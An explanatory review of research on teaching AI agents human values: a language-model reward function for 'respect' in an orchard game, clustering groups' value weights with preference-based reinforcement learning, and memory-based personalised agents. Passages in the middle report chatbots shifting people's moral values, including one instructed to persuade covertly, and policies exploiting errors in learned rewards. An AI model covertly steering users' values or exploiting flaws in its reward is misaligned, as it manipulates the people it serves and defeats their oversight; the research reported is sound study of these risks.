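
If the probabilities for the brief step over the boundary are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.90. If the agent stays at home, they might be 0.97 and 0.03, so U would be 0.06. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent would stop asking questions once the probabilities of the two words differed by more than 0.8 for every trajectory.

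### A language model as a personal reward function

The finished reward function is the same language model with the whole conversation in its instructions. It reads a new trajectory and returns 1 if "respectful" is the more probable word and 0 otherwise. The model's parameters never change, so everything it has learned about the participant is text that a person could read and edit.

Because the model takes whole trajectories as input, it can apply rules about the order of events. Some participants wanted the agent to pick up garbage before eating apples. Others excused the agent for entering another orchard if its owner had entered the agent's orchard first. A reward function that used only the current positions could not represent either rule.

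The reflection in step 3 partly makes up for a weakness in the clustering. Trajectories with similar positions can differ in the one detail that matters to a person, so the chosen clips may never include a theft. The system can still learn how the person views theft if the language model mentions it during the reflection.

The threshold is harder to justify. A low U means that the language model is confident, but Blair and colleagues don't report how often its confident judgements were right. In the earlier version, the model is also instructed to reason in writing before it answers, and that reasoning may make it certain by the time it reaches the deciding word.

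According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), the first few choices people make may not reflect the preferences they settle on. In the orchard system, a person's early comments stay in the conversation, so unless the person revises them, the language model has to infer which ones they still stand by.

The reward function also covers only respect. An agent that cared about nothing else could satisfy the participant by standing still in its own orchard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between judging how good something is of its kind and judging what is best all things considered. Calling a trajectory respectful is a judgement of the first kind, so somebody still has to decide how to weigh respect against gathering apples.

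### Two studies

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 of them taught it what they meant by respect in the orchards. In the second, nine taught it how a self-driving car with failed brakes should choose between staying on course and swerving. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a collection in which the possible victims differ in number, age, species and whether they are crossing legally.

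After the conversation, all participants labelled the same 50 scenarios. The researchers used 20 of each person's labels to test the models and the other 30 to train neural networks for comparison. Some networks learned from one person's labels and others from everyone's combined. Another comparison used a language model that saw the person's comments but not the reflective part of the conversation.

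The scores for respect are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful trajectories, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Examples from each person | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflection | 4 (respect) or 6 (driving) | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 4 (respect) or 6 (driving) | 59% | 53% |
| Individual network, numerical input | 30 | 59% | 79% |
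| Pooled network, numerical input | 30 | 48% | 77% |
| Individual network, image input | 30 | – | 67% |
| Pooled network, image input | 30 | – | 77% |

Reflection was associated with a gain of 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reflection. According to the earlier version, the comparison model received only the comments that people made before reflecting, which would leave out the extra example from step 4. According to the later version, it received both kinds of example. Both versions report the same scores. They also name different language models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5. Both models are old, and a current one might do considerably better with the same conversations.

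The system needed few examples, but it didn't save people time. Conversations about respect took 16 minutes on average, while labelling 30 trajectories took about 8 minutes, or 16 seconds each. For the driving dilemmas, an individual network trained on about 7 minutes of labelling reached 79%, compared with 65% from an 18-minute conversation. Conversation is more attractive when people can explain their reasons but labelled examples are scarce.

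The studies also barely tested the stopping rule. To save time, the researchers limited each participant to one pass through each loop, so they did not find out how many questions it would take to meet the threshold.

### How far people's definitions differed

Participants in the first study used 12 features between them to judge respect. The person in the walkthrough used one, while three others used seven each. Only two participants used the same set. Many also combined features conditionally or ranked them, so two people who used the same features could still disagree.

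Blair and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's features with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features both used divided by the number that either used. If one person considers only the orchard boundary, and another considers the boundary, theft and garbage, their overlap is 1/3. The average overlap was 0.36 for respect and 0.46 for the driving dilemmas. In the driving dilemmas, eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise casualties, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the law.

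The participants' labels followed the same pattern. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.34 for respect and 0.46 for driving, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

This helps explain when a personal model was useful. For respect, the individual networks scored 59%, while the pooled network did no better than guessing. For driving, the individual and pooled networks scored about the same when they received a numerical summary of each dilemma. When they learned from images, which is harder, the pooled network scored 10 points higher. The reflective system, which is also a personal model, beat the pooled network by 20 points on respect but scored below both pooled networks on driving.

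Blair and colleagues conclude that people defined respect differently, because the network trained on pooled labels failed on respect despite having 630 of them. The features people mentioned support this conclusion, but the network's failure is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The 630 labels covered at most 50 trajectories, so pooling added opinions without adding many situations. Participants also agreed more than chance would predict, so a network that had learned what they agreed on should have done better than guessing.

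Personalising can also make a model less accurate for people who hold common views. *VISTA* (2026) introduces a system that estimates a user's values from a few survey answers and adjusts a language model to match. On one set of forced-choice questions, its accuracy improved overall but fell by 3.7 points when the user held the majority view. Knowing how much people differ is therefore useful before building a separate model for each person or for each group with similar values.

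### Whether the questions steer the answers

Several participants in the orchard study told interviewers that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. Some narrowed their definitions, and others considered things they hadn't thought of before. Blair and colleagues present this as a benefit of reflection, but the language model selected the alternatives. A participant who received suggestions about garbage and theft might have reached a different definition if the suggestions had been about entering an orchard while its owner was away.

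Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so the accuracy scores can't show whether the system learned the definitions people already had or gave them new ones. Suppose somebody starts with the boundary rule, then hears the suggestion about garbage and decides that tidying a neighbour's orchard is respectful. Their labels will follow the new rule. The reflective system has a record of the conversation that produced this rule, while a model that sees only the earlier comments has only the old one. The reflective system would score higher even if it had talked the person into its own suggestion.

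The driving study partly addresses this. Only one of the nine participants revised their comments, and one said in the interview that their rules had stayed the same throughout. The reflective system still did better, which Blair and colleagues take as evidence that reflection helps people express views they already hold. That is plausible, but nine people are too few to rule out the other explanation. A better test would have people label some scenarios before and after the conversation, and compare them with a group that labelled twice without a conversation.

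Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran an experiment closer to this design. They asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text.

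The chatbots had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. Even so, on a six-point scale, people who talked to one shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal interests, mainly achievement and status, than those who read the text. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted. The conversations took longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the effect.

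Rahman and colleagues warn that when a system elicits values through a language model, a profile recorded straight after the conversation may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind. They suggest measuring values beforehand, using a separate method, or asking again later. The orchard participants labelled their scenarios straight after talking to a system that went further than these chatbots by naming features they might want to adopt, and nobody asked them again later.

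The effects of deliberate steering can last much longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements moved in the intended direction and had moved further two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot had no effect. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Persuasion may not need to be deliberate, since in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) voice conversations with language models shifted people's opinions without any instruction to persuade.

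A person's agreement is therefore a poor safeguard. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, showed 20 people an account of their values that an AI had drawn from a month of their chats. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values, although the AI tended to overestimate how much participants cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on the AI's explanations. In the orchard system, someone might accept a hypothesis about what they mean by respect because it sounds perceptive.

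Kanwal and Tran give a more basic reply to the objection, arguing that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation." On this view, no method can avoid influencing people, so designers should ask which kinds of influence are acceptable. The orchard study offers some support, since participants said the example clips also challenged their definitions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) likewise cites research in which people's judgements about allocating kidneys varied with the feedback they received and who gave it.

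Kanwal and Tran propose that people should endorse the changes on reflection and that designers should set limits on manipulation. The first condition is hard to check, because whatever changed a person's mind may also have produced their endorsement. But it still gives designers a reason to prefer some designs over others. For example, the orchard system could ask for the person's own criteria before suggesting any, vary its suggestions between users and record who introduced each criterion. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from language, predicts that verifying feedback will become a bigger obstacle than generating it, and lists where feedback came from among the things developers will need to track.

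Avoiding all suggestions also has a drawback. *VISTA* acknowledges that a model adjusted to a user's values may reinforce the views they already have, including harmful ones. A person who had never considered the neighbours' side of the boundary might be glad that somebody raised it.

### Before the agent acts and while it works

In both studies, the whole process took place before any agent acted on the results. Blair and colleagues tested the reward functions but did not train an agent with them. They intend the reward function to stand in for the person during training, which can take millions of steps. A comment the person made after training would not affect the agent's next decision, so the system as tested does not learn online.

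The questions about uncertain trajectories could continue during operation. An agent could describe a plan to the language model and ask the person when the model gave the two words almost equal probability. Adding the person's answer to the model's instructions would affect its next judgement without retraining. The answer would affect the agent's behaviour only if the agent also consulted the model when choosing between plans, much as the robot scouts compared candidate plans under their current weights.

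Blair and colleagues warn that consulting a language model throughout training can be too expensive. They suggest having the model write the reward function as code, which would be cheaper but less flexible. Comparing a few plans before each decision would take far fewer calls to the model than training does.

Choosing varied clips has to come first, because it requires a stock of trajectories. Reflection could happen at either stage. The earlier version proposes alternating between training the agent and collecting feedback, so that people can respond to mistakes the agent makes. This would help because an agent that has learned to hunt for apples may produce trajectories quite unlike the random ones people commented on at the start.

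Temporary influence also matters more when people reflect during a task. Rahman and colleagues found the largest shift immediately after the conversation, while people were still dealing with the dilemma they had discussed. If an agent waited at a neighbour's boundary to ask what respect required, it would act on the answer before any such shift could fade.

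## Learning the differing values of a group

The orchard system built a separate reward function for each person. That is impractical for an agent that serves a whole town, but a single average of everyone's wishes may suit nobody. As a compromise, the algorithm in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) groups people with similar priorities into a few clusters and trains a policy for each one.

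### Separating a value's meaning from its weight

Two passengers may disagree about a car's route because they care about comfort to different degrees, or because they mean different things by comfort. For example, one may dislike bumps and the other sharp turns. To tell these cases apart, the algorithm asks people which trajectory in each pair better serves each value and which they prefer overall.

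It uses the answers about each value to learn a reward vector, which gives every action a in every situation s one score per value:

$$\mathbf{R}(s,a) = \big(R_1(s,a), \dots, R_m(s,a)\big)$$

These scores represent what each value means in that setting, and the whole society shares them. Each cluster also has its own value weights W, which the algorithm learns mainly from the overall preferences. A trajectory's score for a cluster is the weighted sum over all its steps:

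$$A_W(\tau) = \sum_t W \cdot \mathbf{R}(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 2 for comfort, and another scores 4 for speed and 9 for comfort.

| Weights on speed and comfort | First route (10, 2) | Second route (4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 4.4 | 7.5 |

The two clusters agree completely on how fast and comfortable each route is, but they choose different routes. Anyone whose weight on speed is above about 0.54 prefers the first route, so one choice shows only whether a person's weight is above or below that value. The algorithm needs many comparisons to estimate the weights, and it interprets the comparisons with the noisy-rational model.

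The algorithm has to learn the meanings and weights together, because learning the meanings first can fail. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an earlier version of the method for one-off choices, shows why. Suppose option A scores (1, 0) on two values and option B scores (0, 1). People rank option C between them on both values, so an algorithm that learned the meanings first could score C as (0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7). Somebody then prefers A to B and B to C. If C scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit these preferences. If C scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights fit, because preferring A to B requires more weight on the first value and preferring B to C requires more on the second.

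### Asking, assigning, fitting and training

The algorithm starts with a stored set of comparisons and makes a first guess that matches at least 85% of the answers. It then repeats five steps:

1. Act. In a simulator, the agent picks one cluster's weights, follows its current policy for them and stores what happens.
2. Ask. At regular intervals, it selects some people at random and asks them to compare pairs of stored trajectories.
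3. Assign. It puts each person in the cluster whose weights best reproduce their overall preferences.
4. Fit. It adjusts the reward vector and the clusters' weights to match the answers, giving priority to the answers about individual values. It goes through steps 3 and 4 twice before moving on.
5. Train. It rescores its stored experience with the new reward vector and improves its policies.

If two clusters end up with almost the same weights, the algorithm merges them.

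Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the feedback "online" because the questions alternate with training. The whole process runs in a simulator, so an answer shapes the next round of training and has no immediate effect on an agent in operation. However, one neural network provides the policies for all the clusters and takes the weights as an input. An operating agent could therefore change its behaviour as soon as a person's answers moved that person to another cluster, though the researchers didn't test this.

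The algorithm also asks for far more answers than people could give. According to the settings that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list for one of their tests, it asked 11 of 15 simulated people to judge 300 pairs of trajectories each, every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That is about 88,000 pairs per person, with three judgements for each pair. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need fewer queries.

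### Coherence, representativeness and conciseness

The algorithm has three measures of success, all based on how often two rankings disagree about the same pairs:

| Measure | What it compares | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The learned meaning of each value and each person's own judgements | People would accept the learned meanings |
| Representativeness | Each person's overall preferences and their cluster's | The clusters suit their members |
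| Conciseness | The preferences of the two most similar clusters | No cluster duplicates another |

Giving everybody their own cluster would make representativeness as high as possible, but some clusters would be nearly identical, so conciseness would fall towards zero. Merging clusters has the opposite effect. The algorithm looks for the most coherent meanings and, given those, tries to minimise

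$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

Since conciseness lies between 0 and 1, it can at most halve this figure. Representativeness matters much more, as the researchers intended.

Coherence and representativeness can also conflict. The 2025 study used real data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. With a single cluster and meanings that fully matched the definitions of the values, the method reproduced 81% of their choices. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues stopped raising the penalty for incoherent meanings, the method reproduced 90%, but it did so by learning a different meaning of "time efficiency", which ranked only 64% of route pairs correctly.

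### Two synthetic societies

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the 2026 algorithm on two synthetic societies. In the first, 15 simulated people judged how firefighters should handle a burning building. The two values were professionalism (following best practice) and proximity (saving lives above all else). For example, stopping to find out more about the fire scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. That action is worth 0.7 to somebody who gives professionalism a weight of 0.8 and proximity 0.2, but −0.2 to somebody with those weights reversed. In the second society, 28 simulated people judged a car that had to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy roads (comfort).

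The researchers compared the algorithm with their 2025 method, which learns only from the stored comparisons, and with PbMORL, which asks questions during training but doesn't look for clusters. They assigned people to clusters after PbMORL had finished. They also trained policies on the true reward vector to show what was achievable. The last column gives the maximum utility loss, which is the most that the clusters' policies fall short of the policies trained on the true reward vector for any set of weights.

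| Society | Method | Clusters found | Coherence | Representativeness | Conciseness | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 2025 method | 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 46.7 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| Firefighters | 2026 algorithm | 4 or 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Car | 2025 method | 1 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 18.6 |
| Car | PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
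| Car | 2026 algorithm | 4 to 6 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

In the firefighter test, the 2025 method predicted people's preferences about as well as PbMORL did, but its policies were useless. Training a policy to maximise a learned reward favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that nobody has judged and that the reward function scores wrongly. Asking people about the agent's own behaviour during training can expose such mistakes. But the 2025 method also learned from only about 100 comparisons per person for each kind of judgement, so the test doesn't show how much of PbMORL's advantage came from asking during training and how much came from having far more data.

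The 2026 algorithm did best on coherence and representativeness in both societies. With the car, its policies were only slightly better than PbMORL's, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. It learned comfort poorly, ranking only 75% of pairs correctly, although it reproduced 91% of overall preferences. An agent can therefore reproduce most of a cluster's preferences even when it has learned one of the values behind them poorly.

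The researchers had created five sets of weights for the firefighter society and 14 for the car society, but the algorithm usually found fewer clusters than that. This may do little harm, because different weights often lead to the same preferences. Fewer than half of the firefighter clusters had a policy that exactly matched one of the best possible ones, though most came close. In some runs, two clusters with different preferences ended up with the same policy.

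All the simulated people in each society shared one true reward vector and combined its scores using fixed weights. These are the algorithm's two main assumptions, so the tests show how well it works when both are true but provide no evidence that they are.

### Do people agree on what a value means?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a society nearly agrees on what each value means, and give medicine as an example. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) provides mixed evidence. The researchers asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. Across 23 values, only seven examples in Brazil and seven in the United Kingdom came from at least half of the people asked about the value in question. None did in India, where participants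 answered in English and may have struggled to express themselves.

People were better at recognising examples than at producing the same ones. In a second study, Brazilian and British students saw descriptions of behaviour and chose, from a list of six, the value that each one promoted. For 86 of 137 behaviours, both groups clearly favoured the value that the researchers had expected. But some differences were large. Most Brazilians associated travelling with pleasure, while most Britons associated it with freedom. For "Living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of the Britons chose freedom.

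The algorithm's questions are closer to those in the second study, since people judge behaviour against a named value. But the algorithm needs people to agree on a finer distinction, namely which of two trajectories serves the value better. The orchard participants made similar judgements and agreed only modestly about which trajectories were respectful. A shared meaning is more plausible for values with an obvious measure, such as saving time, than for respect.

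People may also disagree about what is safe. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that culture mattered to safety ratings even in datasets that weren't designed to bring out cultural disagreement. It also cites earlier findings that people's moral values and rating behaviour predict their safety judgements better than broad demographic categories do. Those earlier findings support the decision to cluster people by their answers instead of their nationality or age.

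Low coherence would warn designers that people disagree about a value's meaning, but coherence is an average, so it can stay high when only a minority disagrees. Suppose nine people in ten fully accept the learned meaning of comfort, and the tenth disagrees with it on half of all pairs. Coherence would still be 0.95, about as high as in the firefighter test. The algorithm would then try to explain the minority's choices with unusual weights, when these people actually mean something different by comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a shared meaning may not exist in multicultural societies, and suggest that future work learn separate meanings for different people.

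### Do values trade off linearly?

The other assumption is that people add up their values using fixed weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about individual agents, places this approach within a form of utilitarianism that treats values as different perspectives on how good an action is. The paper accepts that putting values into a form a computer can use may require simplifications.

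As a result, fixed weights can never select some compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. With any weights that sum to 1, one of the first two policies scores at least 5, while the third always scores 4. Somebody who insists on a minimum of both values would choose the third, but no set of weights can represent that person. The simulated societies included nobody like this. Fixed weights also could not capture the drone ship's duty to a sailor in sight.

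Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used Swiss train data to test their approach on real choices. They assumed that travellers cared about saving time, saving money and comfort, which they defined as fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. One set of weights for all travellers reproduced 80.7% of the choices, and dividing the travellers into three clusters raised this to 84.5%. A neural network that scored routes without being restricted to these values reached 96.4%. The researchers conclude that the travellers' preferences were too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. However, the figures appear to measure how well each model fitted the choices it had learned from. Each traveller also judged different routes, so the neural network may have partly memorised their answers.

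The weights are also hard to interpret. About 262 of the 388 travellers ended up in a cluster with a weight of 0.92 on comfort, but this may not mean that most people hardly cared about time or money. In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and the researchers left it to the model to determine which was more comfortable. They suspect that this flexibility led the one-cluster version to attribute choices to comfort that had little to do with it. The same may have happened with three clusters.

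The two smaller clusters are easier to understand. One, with about 88 travellers, mainly valued time and had more than twice the average share of business trips. The other, with about 38, mainly valued low cost and had nearly twice the average share of shopping trips. The algorithm had no data on the purpose of the trips, so these patterns suggest that it found real differences. But the same person may travel for work on Monday and go shopping on Saturday, so the clusters may partly describe types of trip. As a next step, the researchers propose weights that depend on context.

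### From the values of groups to a decision

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the work of finding out what a group values into three steps. The 2026 algorithm covers only some of this work:

| Step | Question | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which values matter here? | Takes a list from its designers |
| Estimation | How does each person prioritise them? | Learns weights for each cluster and assigns people to clusters |
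| Aggregation | What does the society want as a whole? | Produces several sets of weights without choosing between them |

It also learns what each value means in the setting, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out is not one of the three steps.

When designers identify the relevant values, some mistakes are hard to detect. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen called Amber, who takes part in an online consultation about COVID-19 rules. The system infers that her values differ from society's. It may have misread her behaviour, or its list of values may lack something she cares about, so Amber's software agent investigates, for example by asking why she voted for a particular proposal. The clustering algorithm does not collect such reasons. If Amber cared most about privacy and the list contained only safety and freedom, it would put her in the closest cluster, even though none fitted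 her well.

Liscio and colleagues argue that a society may need several sets of values when people fall into distinct groups, because a single consensus might represent nobody. The clusters meet this need when an agent can treat each group differently, as a route planner can. But a fire crew with only one building to save can't follow every cluster's policy at once.

Somebody then has to choose a rule for combining the clusters. A utilitarian rule finds the consensus closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule tries to limit how far the consensus is from the person it suits least. If the Swiss railway could offer only one kind of service, the utilitarian rule would favour the large comfort cluster, and the egalitarian rule would give more influence to the 38 or so travellers who mainly wanted cheap tickets. Liscio and colleagues warn that the egalitarian rule is easier to manipulate,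 because one person can significantly change the result by misreporting their values.

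## Language-model agents that remember a user's preferences

The clustering algorithm used tens of thousands of judgements from each simulated person. An agent built on a language model can learn a preference from one sentence, because it can interpret the sentence and store it as a note. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents such an agent, called PAHF, which starts with an empty memory for each user and learns as it operates.

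### How the loop works

PAHF handles each request in five steps:

1. Consult the memory. The agent retrieves the few notes closest in meaning to the request and the objects in view. A language model condenses them into whatever matters for the task.
2. Ask. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks the user one question and saves the answer before acting.
3. Act. The agent chooses an action based on the request, the notes and any answer.
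4. Take correction. If the result is wrong, the user says so.
5. Rewrite the memory. A language model checks whether the user's remark contains anything personal, ignores remarks such as "thank you", and condenses the rest into a short note. If an existing note is similar enough, the model merges the two. Otherwise, it adds the new one.

The agent's notes describe what the user likes in plain sentences, without value weights or probabilities. Because the agent has no number to lower as a note ages, it treats a preference from last year like one from this morning.

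### One request before and after a change of taste

In one of the paper's examples, a simulated user called Avery asks for their favourite drink. Herbal tea, coffee, iced tea and rice cakes are on the counter. PAHF's memory is empty, so it asks which drink is Avery's favourite, saves the answer, herbal tea, and picks up the tea. When Avery later asks for their favourite drink again, PAHF finds the saved note and brings herbal tea without asking.

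Avery then starts to prefer coffee and repeats the original request with the same things on the counter. PAHF finds the note about tea, sees nothing ambiguous and picks up the tea. Avery explains that they now prefer coffee to herbal tea. PAHF rewrites the note and brings coffee the next time.

A version of the agent that can ask but can't learn from corrections is still bringing tea at the end. A version that learns only from corrections can't ask, so at the first request it guesses coffee because many people like it, and Avery has to correct it.

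Avery makes the correction easy by saying that their taste has changed. In another example, Kate's favourite drink is Coke, but Kate prefers tea when sleepy. If Kate turned down a Coke and said only "tea, please", the agent couldn't tell a lasting change from an exception, and it might overwrite a note that was still correct. The simulated users avoid this problem by explaining why they want something different.

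### Four agents compared

Liang and colleagues tested four agents in two domains. In the household domain, a robot fetches or puts away objects by choosing one of four actions described in text. The 40 simulated users had deliberately unusual tastes, so that common sense would not be enough. In the shopping domain, the agent chooses one of three products for each of 20 simulated users, or buys nothing. A product is acceptable only if all its listed features are acceptable, and many of the wrong products have just one unacceptable feature.

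The test had four phases, each with 30 tasks per household user or 45 per shopper:

1. The agents start with empty memories and learn from whatever feedback their design allows, going through the tasks several times.
2. They face new tasks without any feedback, so they have to rely on memory.
3. The tasks from the first phase return, but the users' preferences have changed.
4. The agents face new tasks under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

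The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed correctly in the two test phases.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

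In the household, the agent that learned only by asking questions did worse after users' preferences changed than the agent with no memory. Once it had saved notes, it no longer treated requests as ambiguous, so it rarely asked even though it was consistently wrong. T-ARTUE's questions likewise failed to correct wrong assumptions when the expert offered no criticism. Some of the gap between the household agents may be because the researchers reversed each user's outlook, so someone who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. The new preference is closer to what most people would guess, which may be why the agent with no memory improved.

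Questions helped most at the start. On the first pass through the tasks, the agents that could ask questions made far fewer mistakes than the agent that could only guess and be corrected. By the test phases, the correction-only agent had nearly caught up, which suggests that corrections could eventually teach an agent most of the same preferences. PAHF still led it by 0.5 to 3.4 points, though the smallest lead is well within the margin of error.

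The shopping results don't fit this explanation as well. The agent with questions only improved from 34.4% to 56.0% after the preferences changed. The agent with no memory did no better on the later test, so the improvement wasn't due to an easier test. One possible reason is that the agent could ask only one question per task about products with three features, so it may still have had gaps in its knowledge of the old preferences to ask about. An agent with an incomplete memory may therefore be easier to update than one whose memory seems complete.

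Language models simulated all these users, except that a program judged each purchase and named the feature that was wrong. The simulated users were available to correct mistakes throughout the learning phases. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to handle users who contradict themselves or give mistaken feedback.

### Why correction matters when the agent is confident

Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent that ignores corrections can keep making mistakes indefinitely. Suppose Avery makes T identical requests, and their taste changes from tea to coffee at a random point. The agent sees the same request and the same drinks every time, so it can't tell when the change happens. The best it can do is bring tea for the first half and coffee for the second, which is wrong about T/4 times on average. Over 100 requests, that is about 25 mistakes, while an agent that updates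 its memory after the first complaint makes only one.

Questions deal with the requests that are ambiguous. Let K be the number of times the user's preferences change and γ the fraction of requests that are ambiguous. If the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, and every answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was, then

$$\text{expected mistakes} \le K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

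If a user makes 100 requests, 30% of them ambiguous, and their tastes change twice, an agent that never asks questions makes at most 32 mistakes. Asking one question with three possible answers per ambiguous request lowers the limit to 12, and asking two lowers it to about 5. More of these questions can't reduce the two mistakes that come from changes in taste. Unlike the guarantees for assistance games with changing preferences, this limit doesn't require the user to follow an algorithm. They only have to answer truthfully and object when something is wrong.

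The result depends on the rule that the agent asks only when it is unsure. An agent could instead check an old note now and then by asking whether Avery still prefers tea. It might then discover a change before bringing the wrong drink, though it would also ask some unnecessary questions. The four-agent comparison doesn't include an agent like this, so it doesn't show that correction is the only remedy for an outdated memory.

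The proof also assumes that one correction fixes everything a change affected. But the researchers changed the household users' preferences in all nine categories at once, and learning that someone now wants an energy drink when drowsy doesn't reveal that they also want their things on low shelves instead of high ones. Knowing the reasons behind preferences could help, but PAHF asks which item a person wants, not why. The user who switched to energy drinks, for example, had stopped believing that rest cures tiredness, which might affect other choices too.

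### Counting choices instead of interpreting notes

Unlike Avery, users often don't state their preferences. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which people state, from implicit ones, which an agent has to infer from behaviour. The researchers note that explicit preferences tell an agent a lot but are rare. A user who always likes the same weather service may never mention it.

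Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, argue that a language model is the wrong tool for learning a user's implicit preferences. In their system, the model works out what kind of service the user needs, and a small program on the user's device picks a specific service based on past successes. The model then overrides the program's choice if the user named a particular service.

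The experiment compared this system with more familiar designs, using 60 tools, 50 synthetic users and 500 requests per user. The table shows accuracy on new requests with GPT-5.2 as the language model. In the second column, each user has one favourite tool for each kind of task. In the third, users vary their choices at random, so no agent could always be right.

| How the agent chooses | One favourite | Varying choices |
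|---|---|---|
| Language model with no history | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Language model shown the last five successes | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Language model shown the full record | 64.8% | 38.6% |
| Success rates, with the model checking for named tools | 86.8% | 43.0% |
| Success rates plus exploration, with the same check | 86.9% | 47.3% |

With the full record, the language model had the same successes and attempts that the simplest program used, but it made worse use of them, so its judgement limited it more than its memory did.

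Exploration matters when preferences change. Suppose an agent that simply picks the drink with the highest success rate has served Avery tea 20 times without complaint and has never served coffee. After Avery's taste changes, tea's success rate falls to 20/21, then 20/22, and so on, but never reaches coffee's rate of zero. The agent will keep serving tea until Avery asks for coffee by name. An exploring agent instead scores each option k by

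$$s_k = \hat r_k + \alpha u_k$$

where r̂ is its estimate of how well the option will do, u is its uncertainty about that estimate, and α sets how much it favours options it knows little about. As tea keeps failing, coffee's bonus for being unfamiliar eventually puts it ahead.

Gan and colleagues tested this with a smaller language model and synthetic users whose choices varied, changing every user's preferences halfway through. The program based on success rates was 29.6% accurate, compared with 42.2% when preferences stayed the same. Adding exploration raised these figures to 41.6% and 45.6%. The exploring agent therefore recovered using only yes-or-no feedback, but it needed a series of failures to learn what Avery told PAHF in one sentence.

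Counting loses its advantage when requests already make clear what the user wants, and following habits can then make results worse. In a version of the test where every ordinary request described the right tool without naming it, a language model with no history scored 93.4%, while the exploring system scored 62.5%.

### Memories that affect the wrong decisions

An up-to-date note can also cause trouble if the agent applies it too widely. In an example from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an agent remembers that its user skims novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue at work, the agent chooses a quick check of the data instead of a comprehensive one, even though the user's reading habits don't justify that choice.

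The paper's benchmark, MemDrift, contains 105 such cases. Each pairs a professional task with memories of a personal trait, such as impatience or thrift, that should not affect the task. Dabas and colleagues counted how many important settings an agent changed for the worse compared with its choices without memories. Across eight models, the rate was 38% to 83% with these memories and 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

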